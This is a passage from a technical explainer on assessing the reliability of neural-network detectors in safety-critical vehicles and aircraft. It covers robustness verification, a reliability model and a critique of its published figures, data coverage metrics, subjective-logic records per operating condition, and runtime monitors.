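Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained to be provably robust. At a distance of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one network has an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A wider version has 85.4% and 60.3%. However, even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of images for the first network and 14.3% for the second. If all of those images were robust, the certified accuracies would rise to 72.6% and 74.6%. The wider network's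 lower certified accuracy therefore doesn't establish that it is less robust.

Verifiers are also sometimes wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in 2026. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with an AI coding tool, gave none. But the organisers seldom know the right answer in advance and reject a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

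Even a correct proof may not hold for the deployed system, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while the computer in a car rounds every result. Rounding can change the label of an input close to the boundary between two classes. Each proof also covers only the region around one image. It does not cover a photograph of the same pedestrian from another angle or through frost, because that photograph is much farther than 2/255 from the original.

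### The classifier that always answers "dog"

Dong and colleagues warn that evidence of robustness cannot support a reliability claim unless engineers measure robustness against the true label. For example, a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is useless but perfectly robust, since no attack can change its answer and a verifier could prove it robust at any distance. They call the probabilistic measure R(η, *y*) "astuteness" when *y* is the true label. One minus the astuteness is the error rate within the region. The dog classifier has an astuteness of 1 around pictures of dogs and 0 around everything else.

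Measuring astuteness requires the true label of every altered copy. Dong and colleagues rely on earlier research into real image datasets, which found that images with different true labels are always at least 2*r* apart, where *r* is normally three to seven times the distance used in robustness tests. They therefore assume that an altered copy within such a short distance of a labelled image has the same true label.

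Engineers estimate *r* from the data they have, and the smallest gap between differently labelled points can only shrink as more points arrive. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring *r* in service and repeating the assessment if *r* changes much.

### The four steps of the reliability model

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) introduced the model in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, and Dong and colleagues extended it. It divides all possible inputs into small cells and adds up the risk from each. If *Op*ᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the classifier's error rate there, the pmi is:

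λ = Σ *Op*ᵢ λᵢ

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the classifier has to give it one of two labels. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights.

The first step is to choose the cells. The researchers estimated *r* at 0.004013 from the data and gave each cell sides of 0.004, slightly shorter than *r*. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each of which should contain only one true label.

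The second step is to estimate how often an input falls in each cell. The researchers used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each of the *n* collected points *X*ⱼ and averages the bumps:

*Op*(*x*) ≈ (1/*nh*) Σ *K*((*x* − *X*ⱼ)/*h*)

*K* is the shape of the bump and *h* sets its width. The probability of a cell is roughly the density at its centre times its area, which is 0.000016. In this example *h* was 0.2, or 50 times the width of a cell, so the estimated profile is very smooth.

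The third step is to estimate the error rate in each cell. The researchers generate random points in the cell, on the assumption that inputs are spread evenly within it, and count the share that the classifier gets wrong. This requires a true label for the cell, and there are three cases:

- If the cell contains collected points with one label, that label counts as the truth.
- If it contains points with different labels, the researchers set its error rate to 1, which is cautious.
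- If it is empty, the classifier labels the random points itself and the most common answer counts as the truth.

The last step is to add up the products. The researchers treat all the estimates as independent, so the mean and variance are:

E[λ] = Σ E[λᵢ] E[*Op*ᵢ]

V[λ] = Σ (E[λᵢ]² V[*Op*ᵢ] + E[*Op*ᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[*Op*ᵢ])

They then calculate an upper bound with 97.5% confidence as E[λ] + 1.96 √V[λ]. For the running example, they report a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899.

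### Checking the published figures

These three numbers are inconsistent. If the variance were 0.000004, the standard deviation would be 0.002 and the upper bound would be 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.002 = 0.008811. The reported bound of 0.004899 follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. The same is true of the paper's other two synthetic datasets, so the column labelled as variance evidently contains standard deviations.

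A larger problem is the comparison with ordinary testing. The classifier got 1.80% of the test points wrong, nearly four times the upper bound of 0.49%. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error and the model's result are estimates of the same quantity. The gap appears in all three synthetic datasets:

| Dataset | Test error | Average cell error | Estimated pmi | Test error ÷ estimate |
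|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 3.7 |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 9.7 |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 1.5 |

The average cell error gives every cell the same weight, however often inputs fall in it.

Dong and colleagues explain that classifiers trained on such simple data are much more robust than image classifiers, so the average cell error is lower than the test error. They describe their estimate as a "middle point" between these two errors that reflects the operational profile. But when the test points follow the profile, the pmi equals the expected test error by definition, so robustness cannot make it lower. If a robust classifier gets a test point wrong, it will usually get the neighbouring points wrong too.

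Chance is unlikely to account for the gap. If the test set had 1,000 points, for instance, 18 errors would give a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 2.8%, which is still far above the model's bound.

Assuming independence makes the upper bound too low, because all the cell probabilities come from the same data and neighbouring cells are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If all 62,500 errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation could be up to √62,500 = 250 times larger, or about 0.001. The upper bound would then be roughly 0.7%, which is still less than half the test error.

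An inaccurate profile could explain more. With equal weights the estimate is 0.30%, and the fitted profile raises it to 0.49% because inputs are more common near the boundary between the classes, where errors occur. For the estimate to reach 1.80%, inputs would have to fall in the error-prone cells six times as often as they would if spread evenly, but under the fitted profile they fall there only 1.6 times as often. Heavy smoothing may have hidden some of this concentration, but it would have to have hidden most of it to explain the 1.80%.

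### Cells that the classifier labels itself

The labelling of empty cells is a more likely cause. If a classifier gives the same wrong answer everywhere in an empty cell, the model uses that answer as the true label, so the recorded error rate is 0 when the true rate is 1. With two labels, the recorded rate in an empty cell cannot exceed 50%, because at least half of the answers match the majority.

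Suppose the true boundary between red and green runs straight down the square at 0.500, but the classifier places it at 0.522. If inputs are spread evenly, the classifier gets 2.2% of them wrong. Five full columns of cells and half of a sixth lie between the two boundaries. If these cells contain no labelled points, the model records no errors in the five full columns. In the sixth, the classifier's boundary runs through the middle of each cell, so the model records an error rate of 50%. That column contains 0.4% of all inputs, so the estimated pmi is 0.2% instead of 2.2%.

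In empty cells, then, the model detects where the classifier changes its answer, but not whether the change is in the right place. Smaller cells make this problem worse. With cells half as wide, the learned boundary in this example would fall exactly on a cell edge, and the estimate would be zero. More generally, as cells shrink, almost all of them become empty, and those the learned boundary crosses cover less and less of the square. The estimate therefore approaches zero for any classifier with an ordinary boundary, however inaccurate the classifier is.

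The published results fit this explanation. The gap is widest for the sparse data, where the classifier has to label more cells itself, and narrowest for the dense data. The estimates for the labelled cells may also be optimistic, because Dong and colleagues describe the collected points in the running example as the training set, on which the classifier's error was only 0.05%.

They assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label more points there. Without better labels, engineers could cautiously set the error rate of every empty cell to 1. But if 10% of inputs fall in empty cells, the estimated pmi would be at least 10%, which is too high to be useful.

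This matters for conservative Bayesian inference, where assessors might base their prior belief about a network on robustness evidence. In the running example, assessors who trusted the model would start with 97.5% confidence that the failure probability was below 0.49%, although ordinary tests had already put it at 1.80%.

### Extending the model to images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in the input. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Dividing the range of each value into just two parts would give 2³⁰⁷² cells, a number with 925 digits.

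Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the profile from a compressed version of each image. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Each compressed image has 8 numbers for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), 16 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for the underwater vehicle's camera images. They use kernel density estimation to estimate how common each compressed image is, which gives its weight, *w*ᵢ. They then reconstruct each image and treat the region around the reconstruction as a cell.

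They can test only a random sample of *k* regions, so they take a weighted average:

E[λ] = Σ *w*ᵢ E[λᵢ] ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ

Errors within a region may be too rare for simple sampling, which needs around a million samples to find an event with a probability of one in a million. The researchers instead use adaptive multilevel splitting. At each stage, this method keeps the 10% of samples closest to misclassification and generates new ones from them. Six stages reach a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

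Some of the results are higher than the test errors, and others are lower. "Adversarial training" here means replacing the training images with versions altered by an attack.

| Dataset and training | Test error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

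For CIFAR-10, the two measures rank the networks differently. The ordinary network makes about half as many errors on test images, but the model's estimate for it is three times as high.

This version has no empty cells, so the discrepancies need another explanation. One is that the weighting seems to count frequency twice. If the dataset follows the operational profile, common kinds of image already appear in it more often, and a random sample of regions will contain more of them. Weighting the regions by how common they are then favours the common kinds a second time.

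For example, suppose 90% of images are of a common kind with a 1% error rate and 10% are of a rare kind with a 20% error rate. The true pmi is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, which an unweighted average would estimate correctly. If each common image also gets nine times the weight of a rare one, the estimate falls to about 1.2%. This extra weighting could help explain the very low figures for MNIST, where Dong and colleagues found very uneven weights.

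The high figure for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network probably has a different cause. The tests used reconstructed images with random changes of up to 0.1 in every colour value, or about 25 steps out of 255. A camera in good light produces much less noise than this, so the estimate is a better measure of failure under heavy noise than in normal use.

Dong and colleagues also applied their method to CORONET, a decision-tree model with 11 inputs that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. Their estimates agreed with those from 100,000 simple random samples. This agreement supports the sampling method, but it cannot validate the labels or the operational profile, which both sets of estimates depend on.

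Later work has addressed parts of the problem. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for cases where the distribution of alterations is unknown. This could replace the assumption that inputs are spread evenly within a cell. *PRBench* (2025) provides a standardised benchmark for probabilistic robustness. Neither the estimate nor the benchmark would by itself supply the missing labels.

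### When robustness costs accuracy

Training a network to be more robust can make it less accurate on normal images. Dong and colleagues saw this when they trained a detector to recognise five kinds of traffic sign for a small ground robot called Jackal. Adversarial training cut its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 on the training images. The average precision for each sign on the test images shows where the loss occurred:

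| Sign | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.995 | 0.791 |
| Parking | 0.982 | 0.821 |
| Cycle | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Crossing | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| One way | 0.990 | 0.520 |
| Mean | 0.988 | 0.801 |

The detector recognised crossing signs almost as well as before, but its score for one-way signs nearly halved. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability if it reduces accuracy too much. For the underwater vehicle, the mean on test images fell only from 0.917 to 0.854, and their model still estimated a lower pmi after adversarial training.

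How much accuracy a network loses when trained for robustness depends on the task and on how much robustness engineers demand. On MNIST, adversarial training slightly reduced the test error. Among the provably robust CIFAR-10 networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, one trained to resist changes of 2/255 had an accuracy of about 84%, while another of the same design trained to resist changes of 8/255 had 57%.

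Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the system meets disturbed inputs. Suppose an ordinary detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear images and 40% in disturbed ones, while a robust detector misses 4% and 10%. If a share *d* of encounters involves disturbed images, the two detectors miss the same number of pedestrians when:

0.01(1 − *d*) + 0.40*d* = 0.04(1 − *d*) + 0.10*d*

The solution is *d* = 1/11, or about 9%. The ordinary detector is better for a car that meets disturbed images in 2% of encounters, and the robust one is better if the share is 20%. A robustness score contains no information about *d*, so engineers have to measure *d* on the roads where the car will drive.

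## Coverage of operating conditions and performance in each

A detector can perform well on average and still fail in a condition that its test data barely contains. Engineers therefore need to check that the data covers the operational design domain and then measure the detector's performance in each condition.

### Completeness and representativeness

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls a data set complete if it sufficiently covers the whole design domain, and representative if its key characteristics have a similar distribution to those of the inputs in service. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied how to measure these properties in MLEAP, a two-year project for the agency. Their final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), concludes that almost no tools exist for this, so engineers have to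 adapt more general ones.

"Complete" has a narrower meaning in older data-quality standards, where it means that no values are missing from the records. The simplest indicator in the MLEAP report measures this:

completeness = 1 − (records with a missing value ÷ all records)

If 300 of 10,000 test images have no weather label, completeness is 97%. Filling in the labels would raise it to 100%, even if nobody had taken a single image at night. To measure coverage of the domain, engineers divide the operating conditions into categories and count how many contain enough data:

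coverage = categories with at least *t* examples ÷ all categories

ISO/IEC 5259-2, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), lists 23 characteristics, including representativeness, balance, diversity and similarity, which the general standard from 2008 left out. The 2024 standard defines the target population as the one "to which inferences are to be made". For the braking function, this is every pedestrian the car will meet in its design domain.

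To measure representativeness, engineers can compare each category's share of the data with its share of the target population. Half the sum of the absolute differences gives a distance between 0 (identical) and 1 (no overlap). Suppose there are two categories, heavy rain and all other conditions, and 5% of encounters happen in heavy rain but only 1% of the test images show it. The distance is (0.04 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.04, which looks small even though the test set has only a fifth of the heavy-rain share it should. Engineers therefore also need to compare the categories one by one.

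The MLEAP researchers did this for recordings of air-traffic radio. Women made 25% of the recordings, but they are only 4.9% of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide. Splitting the recordings by role showed that the difference came from the controllers' recordings. Women made 49.5% of these, although they are about 20% of controllers. They made 5.6% of the pilots' recordings, close to their share of about 5% of pilots.

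The result also depends on the choice of categories. In data for a drone collision-avoidance system, the researchers split the distance to the other aircraft into four bands. Of 94 million entries, 94.9% were in the band above 2,000 feet and none were in the band from 1,001 to 2,000 feet. The report gives the data 4 out of 4 for including every band, but by its own counts the score should be 3. The researchers chose the bands arbitrarily and later judged them unsuitable. They recommend that experts define the categories from knowledge of the application rather than fit them to the data.

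### Balance and label quality

Balance is how evenly the data is spread across categories. Engineers can measure it with entropy, divided by its largest possible value:

balance = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ ÷ ln *K*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the data in category *i* and *K* is the number of categories. The score is 1 if all shares are equal and 0 if everything is in one category. It is 0.17 for the four distance bands in the drone data. A data set can be balanced between classes but unbalanced within them. For example, one with equal numbers of cars and pedestrians may contain hardly any children, so one method in the EASA report also calculates entropy within each class.

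Balance and representativeness conflict when conditions are not equally common. If heavy rain makes up 5% of use, a perfectly representative data set has a balance of only 0.29. Balancing it perfectly would raise the share of rain to 50%, ten times its share in use. The MLEAP researchers consider this trade-off unavoidable, because developers have to over-represent rare cases for a network to learn them.

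*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) requires test data to be representative, unseen during development and correctly labelled. If 10 of the 1,000 "pedestrians" in a test set are really posters of people, a perfect detector would ignore the posters, but the test would record a miss rate of 1%.

Jöckel and colleagues use confident learning to find wrong labels. A classifier trained on one part of the data predicts labels for the rest. An image labelled "cyclist" is suspicious if the classifier's probability for "pedestrian" is at least as high as its average for images that people labelled "pedestrian". People then check the suspicious images. The technique can overlook a wrong label if the classifier makes the same mistake as the person who labelled the image, so engineers still have to estimate how many errors remain.

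The indicator is the share of wrong labels in a random sample that experts recheck. If they recheck 300 labels and find no mistakes, up to 1% of all labels could still be wrong, with 95% confidence. At that rate, wrong labels would far outnumber the misses allowed by a requirement of 1 miss in 100,000.

### Why nobody can cover every combination

The number of combinations multiplies with each new condition. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) divides the operating conditions of a self-parking car into measured bands: two for the car's lights, five for surrounding light, three for rain, five for fog, three for snow and three for speed. This gives 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 combinations. Ten more conditions with three bands each would bring the total to about 80 million. Supporting a limit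 of 1 failure in 1,000 in each of the original 1,350 combinations would take about 4 million failure-free tests, or 2,995 per combination.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) aims to make full coverage achievable for VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five variables are the difference in altitude (100 bands), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 each), the time until they are closest (60) and the previous advice (9), which together give 55,296,000 combinations.

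The researchers first removed the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed, which left 192,000 combinations. Their existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 6,455 of these combinations (3.36%), with an average of about 300 rows each.

They then removed combinations that they judged could not lead to a collision. An aircraft that climbs or descends at up to 3,200 feet per minute can change altitude by only so much in the time left. The largest altitude difference that still matters, *τ* seconds before the closest point, is:

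*h*(*τ*) = min(1,500 feet, 100 feet + 53.3 feet × *τ*)

They also left out encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2,001 (2.62%). Coverage fell, but engineers have a shorter list of gaps to fill with new simulations.

Some of these reductions are open to question. The first removed 99.7% of the combinations, and it is valid only if the other aircraft always flies level, as it did in the simulations. Leaving out cases where the aircraft are moving apart assumes the system won't tell a descending pilot to climb back towards the other aircraft, which is the kind of mistake testing should detect.

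Engineers can also shorten the list by reporting gaps at the most general level. A method in the EASA report searches for "maximal uncovered patterns", which are combinations of conditions with too little data even though every broader combination has enough. Suppose a detector needs 100 images per pattern and has 2,000 in rain and 3,000 at night, but only 40 on rainy nights. The method reports "rain at night" once instead of listing it for every speed and type of road. The method works best with a few clear-cut categories.

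Stefani and colleagues count a combination of operating conditions as covered once a single test falls within it, whether or not the system behaved correctly. Full coverage shows only that engineers tested every combination on their list at least once.

### Whether theory can fill the gaps

Since engineers cannot test everything, they rely on a network to generalise, which means to perform about as well on new inputs as on its training data. Learning theory offers upper bounds on the difference. One of the simplest states that, with probability 1 − δ:

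true error ≤ training error + √((ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2*n*)

*N* is the number of different networks that training could have produced, and *n* is the number of independent training examples. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so ln *N* is about 22 million. With 100,000 examples, the square root in the bound is about 10.5, which allows the true error to be up to 1,050 percentage points above the training error. The bound is therefore uninformative for this network. For a network with 13,000 parameters and 100 million examples, the margin is a more useful 3.8 points.

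The MLEAP researchers similarly found that more refined bounds, tested on aviation tasks, were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. All such bounds assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so they do not apply to conditions missing from that data.

### Why a pooled figure misleads

Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather, which makes up 95% of use, and 10% in heavy rain, which makes up the other 5%. The pooled miss rate is:

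0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.6%

This pooled miss rate differs from the rate in each condition. In rain, where 84% of its misses occur, the detector misses one person in ten. As in the earlier example of driving at night, the pooled rate also depends on the operational profile, and rises to 3.1% where heavy rain makes up 30% of use.

A representative test also gives an imprecise estimate of the miss rate in rain. Of 1,000 test pedestrians, only 50 would be in rain, and if the system missed 5 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. Engineers can instead test 500 pedestrians in each condition and weight the two results by the operational profile. This gives a better estimate for rain and also reduces the standard error of the overall miss rate from 0.23 to 0.15 percentage points. Engineers can therefore use balanced test data and still estimate the overall miss rate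 in operation, as long as they know the profile and apply the weights.

### From counts to opinions

Reporting each condition separately leaves some conditions with thousands of tests and others with a handful. Subjective logic is a way to show this difference next to the result. It describes what someone knows about a claim as an opinion with three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* successes, *s* failures and a prior weight *W*, which is usually 2, they are:

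belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

uncertainty = *W* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

After 98 successes and no failures, belief is 98/100 = 0.98, disbelief is 0 and uncertainty is 2/100 = 0.02. An opinion also contains a base rate *a*, the probability someone would assume without evidence. The expected probability of success is belief + *a* × uncertainty, so with a base rate of 0.5 it is 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.99. Bayesian estimation with a flat prior gives the same answer.

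Uncertainty here depends only on the amount of evidence, so 49 successes and 49 failures also give 0.02. This value is not the probability that the claim is wrong. By the earlier method for tests without failures, 98 successes in a row support a failure rate of at most 3% with 95% confidence, which is far too high for a braking function. Engineers can also combine opinions about separate claims along an assurance argument, which a later section covers.

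### How CUBICS keeps a record for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) applies subjective logic to each operating condition. The method is meant for field data, such as the output of a detector in shadow mode, meaning that it runs in the car without influencing it. Engineers choose a few context dimensions, such as rain, wind and time of day, and treat every combination of values as a situation. With two values each, these three dimensions give eight situations.

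Each component has a contract whose assumptions are opinions about which situation the car is in. Its guarantees are separate opinions about whether the component works correctly in each situation. Every new success or failure updates the guarantee for the situation in which it occurred.

Often the car is not sure of the situation, so CUBICS divides the evidence. If there is an 80% probability of rain and the detector misses someone, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. The expected overall probability of success is an average, weighted by how likely each situation is:

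E(success) = Σ E(situation *i*) × E(success in situation *i*)

Dividing the evidence like this can introduce an error that more data will not remove. For example, the detector misses 0.1% of people in clear weather and 10% in heavy rain. Suppose it rains half the time, and the weather sensor always assigns an 80% probability to one kind of weather and is right 80% of the time. As data accumulates, the estimated miss rate approaches 6.8% for rain instead of 10%, and 3.3% for clear weather instead of 0.1%. The error arises because a miss makes rain more likely, but the weights are calculated without using that information.

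CUBICS weights each situation by multiplying the opinions about its separate dimensions, which treats the dimensions as independent. The weights can be wrong if the dimensions are correlated. For example, if 2% of driving is in fog and 10% is at dawn or dusk, multiplying gives foggy dawns and dusks a weight of 0.2%. But if half of all driving in fog happens at those times, the correct weight is 1%.

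### Results on simulated and real data

Herd and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated detector with a known failure rate in each of eight situations. They began with almost complete uncertainty about these rates and ran 5,000 cycles. Every estimate moved close to its true value, though the estimates for rare situations remained more uncertain than those for common ones. But the simulation always provided the true situation, so it did not test the divided updates.

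They then trained YOLOv12-Large, an object detector, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated road images, and evaluated it on its 10,000 validation images. Each person in an image counted as one trial. The table shows the pooled result and the results for three of the situations.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
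| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure does not show the very poor result in fog. Herd and colleagues suggest improving the model where recall is clearly too low, and collecting more data where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is high. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, although a recall of 25% is inadequate. An exact 95% interval for 5 of 22 people detected runs from 8% to 45%, well below the pooled figure. However, the 22 people may come from only a few images, in which case the evidence is weaker than it looks.

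The weighted overall estimate was 65.3%, the same as the pooled one, because the researchers took the weights from the same images. Its uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled estimate for people, and 15 to 25 times across the four classes reported. The researchers conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident, but weighting by the observed frequencies gives the same average, and therefore the same sampling error. The extra uncertainty comes from the rules for combining opinions, which have the effect of reducing the sample from 24,650 people to about 1,150. A better reason to distrust the pooled figure is that the roads where a car will drive may have a different mix of conditions from BDD100K.

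### Priors, wrong labels and other limits

With little data, the result depends on the base rate. When Herd and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, expected recall rose only from 64.99% to 65.03% in clear daytime images, but from 21.7% to 28.3% in fog at dawn or dusk. They describe the change in fog as roughly 3%, but the full range is 6.7 percentage points. The most extreme case was a single truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. Plain recall would be 0%, whereas CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. Neither recall figure is a sound basis for a decision, but the high uncertainty makes that clear.

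Wrong context labels are more dangerous. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the evidence from clear daytime images into the records for snowy nights and for fog at dawn or dusk. Both estimates became too optimistic, and the fog estimate was much more sensitive because it had little data of its own. They report that uncertainty increased as they added wrong evidence, and conclude that mislabelling does not mainly lead to overconfidence.

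Their formula implies the opposite, because uncertainty falls whenever the total count rises. Mislabelling 1% of the clear daytime evidence (27 people found and 15 missed) as fog would raise the fog record's expected recall from 25% to 50% and lower its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. CUBICS never discounts old evidence, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. It counts a missed pedestrian in the distance as heavily as one just in front of the car. It cannot account for situations that nobody defined, so the car needs a runtime monitor to detect inputs outside the domain. The method also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, but at night a detector may do worse with people in dark clothing. Engineers could split the situation by clothing, but each new record would then have less data.

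## Runtime monitors, guards and indicators in service

Engineers record a system's performance in each operating condition they have listed, so the record does not cover conditions they missed. They therefore add runtime monitors and guards, which check the system while it is working. Over weeks and months, indicators collected from the whole fleet show whether the claims they made before release still hold.

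### The component's stated confidence

The cheapest signal to monitor is the confidence score that a detector attaches to each box. The monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. This works only if the scores match how often the detector is right, which engineers measure with the calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by score, compare the average score in each group with the share of answers that are right, and average the gaps:

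calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ ÷ *n*) × |share right in group *i* − average score in group *i*|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i* and *n* is the total. These invented figures for 1,000 boxes give a calibration error of 7.5 percentage points:

| Average score | Boxes | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 90% | 5 points | 3.0 points |
| 75% | 300 | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 points |
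| 55% | 100 | 55% | 0 points | 0 points |

This detector is overconfident. Of every 100 boxes it scores at 75%, 40 are wrong instead of the expected 25.

A confidence score with zero calibration error can still be a poor alarm. A component that reports 97% for every answer and is right 97% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for right and wrong answers. Overconfidence in one condition can also cancel out underconfidence in another. If a detector reports 90% everywhere but is right 92% of the time in clear weather and 72% of the time in fog, and fog makes up a tenth of use, its overall calibration error is zero. A detector also gives no score for a person it has not drawn a box around, so a monitor that relies on these scores does little to catch missed pedestrians.

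### Unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. Many monitors are designed to detect these, but there is no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of small photographs in three steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. A monitor that rejected every image from the first step as out-of-distribution would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

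They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs to see how much it would help. They tested it on 54 combinations of network and data, in which the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or came from attacks. New kinds of object were the easiest case, because the network can never name them correctly. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most combinations, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. In the other two cases, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

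Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the component's errors, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. This goal also changes how engineers should build monitors, which usually learn what is normal from the network's training data. One monitor caught an average of 77% of errors, up from 75%, when it learned only from the training images that the network gets right. Its precision stayed at about 68%.

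Kläs and colleagues add that nobody can measure in absolute terms how well a detector of unfamiliar inputs works, because no test set can represent everything outside the design domain. Engineers can still measure a detector's false-alarm rate and compare detectors with one another. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence but question whether a numerical safety argument should rely on them.

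### Physical limits

A monitor can also compare ordinary sensor readings with fixed limits. Satellite positioning shows whether a car has left the country it was designed for, and a plausibility check can reject a detection if the pedestrian appears to move ten metres from one image to the next. Engineers can verify these checks by conventional methods and can often estimate how many problems the checks will catch.

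Setting the limits can be harder than checking them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance first took limits for their self-parking car from published guidance, such as visibility below 60 metres for the worst class of fog. They then used decision trees to refine the limits from simulated drives. Two of the resulting rules contradict each other. One puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the design domain, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same light and fog if there is little rain. The first rule may have been meant to apply only up to 56.64 km/h, but then the car could drive at 60 km/h in conditions where 50 km/h was forbidden. Engineers need to review learned limits before using them in a guard.

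An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should specify for each condition they monitor. For fog and the braking function, the list might read:

- Assumption: visibility is at least 60 metres.
- Signal: a visibility reading ten times a second.
- Threshold: five readings in a row below 60 metres.
- Response and deadline: slow to 30 km/h within three seconds.
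- Authority: the driver confirms when the fog has cleared.

At 60 km/h, the car travels about 8 metres during the five readings alone. According to the paper, monitors can fail through incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service or too many alerts. Designers therefore have to specify what happens when a monitor fails.

### What a monitor is worth

A monitor that always raised the alarm would catch every error, but the system would never run. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore measure its benefits and costs separately, averaged over the situations the system meets:

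safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

residual hazard = safety with a perfect component − safety with the monitor

availability cost = service without the monitor − service with it

The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard the component would pose without a monitor. If every wrong answer is equally dangerous, the safety gain is the share of all cases in which the monitor catches an error, and the residual hazard is the share in which it misses one. The availability cost is the share in which it rejects a correct answer.

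Suppose a detector is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images and a monitor rejects answers with low confidence scores. These invented figures show the effect of raising the score below which it does so:

| Reject scores below | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 10 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
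| 0.5 | 35 | 60 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 45 | 285 | 4.5% | 0.5% | 28.5% |

The first 20 errors cost half a right answer each. The last 10 cost more than 22 each.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured all three quantities for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the design domain. Another looked for unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges in the image. A third compared values inside the network with those from its correct detections in training. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. The last column here is calculated from their results.

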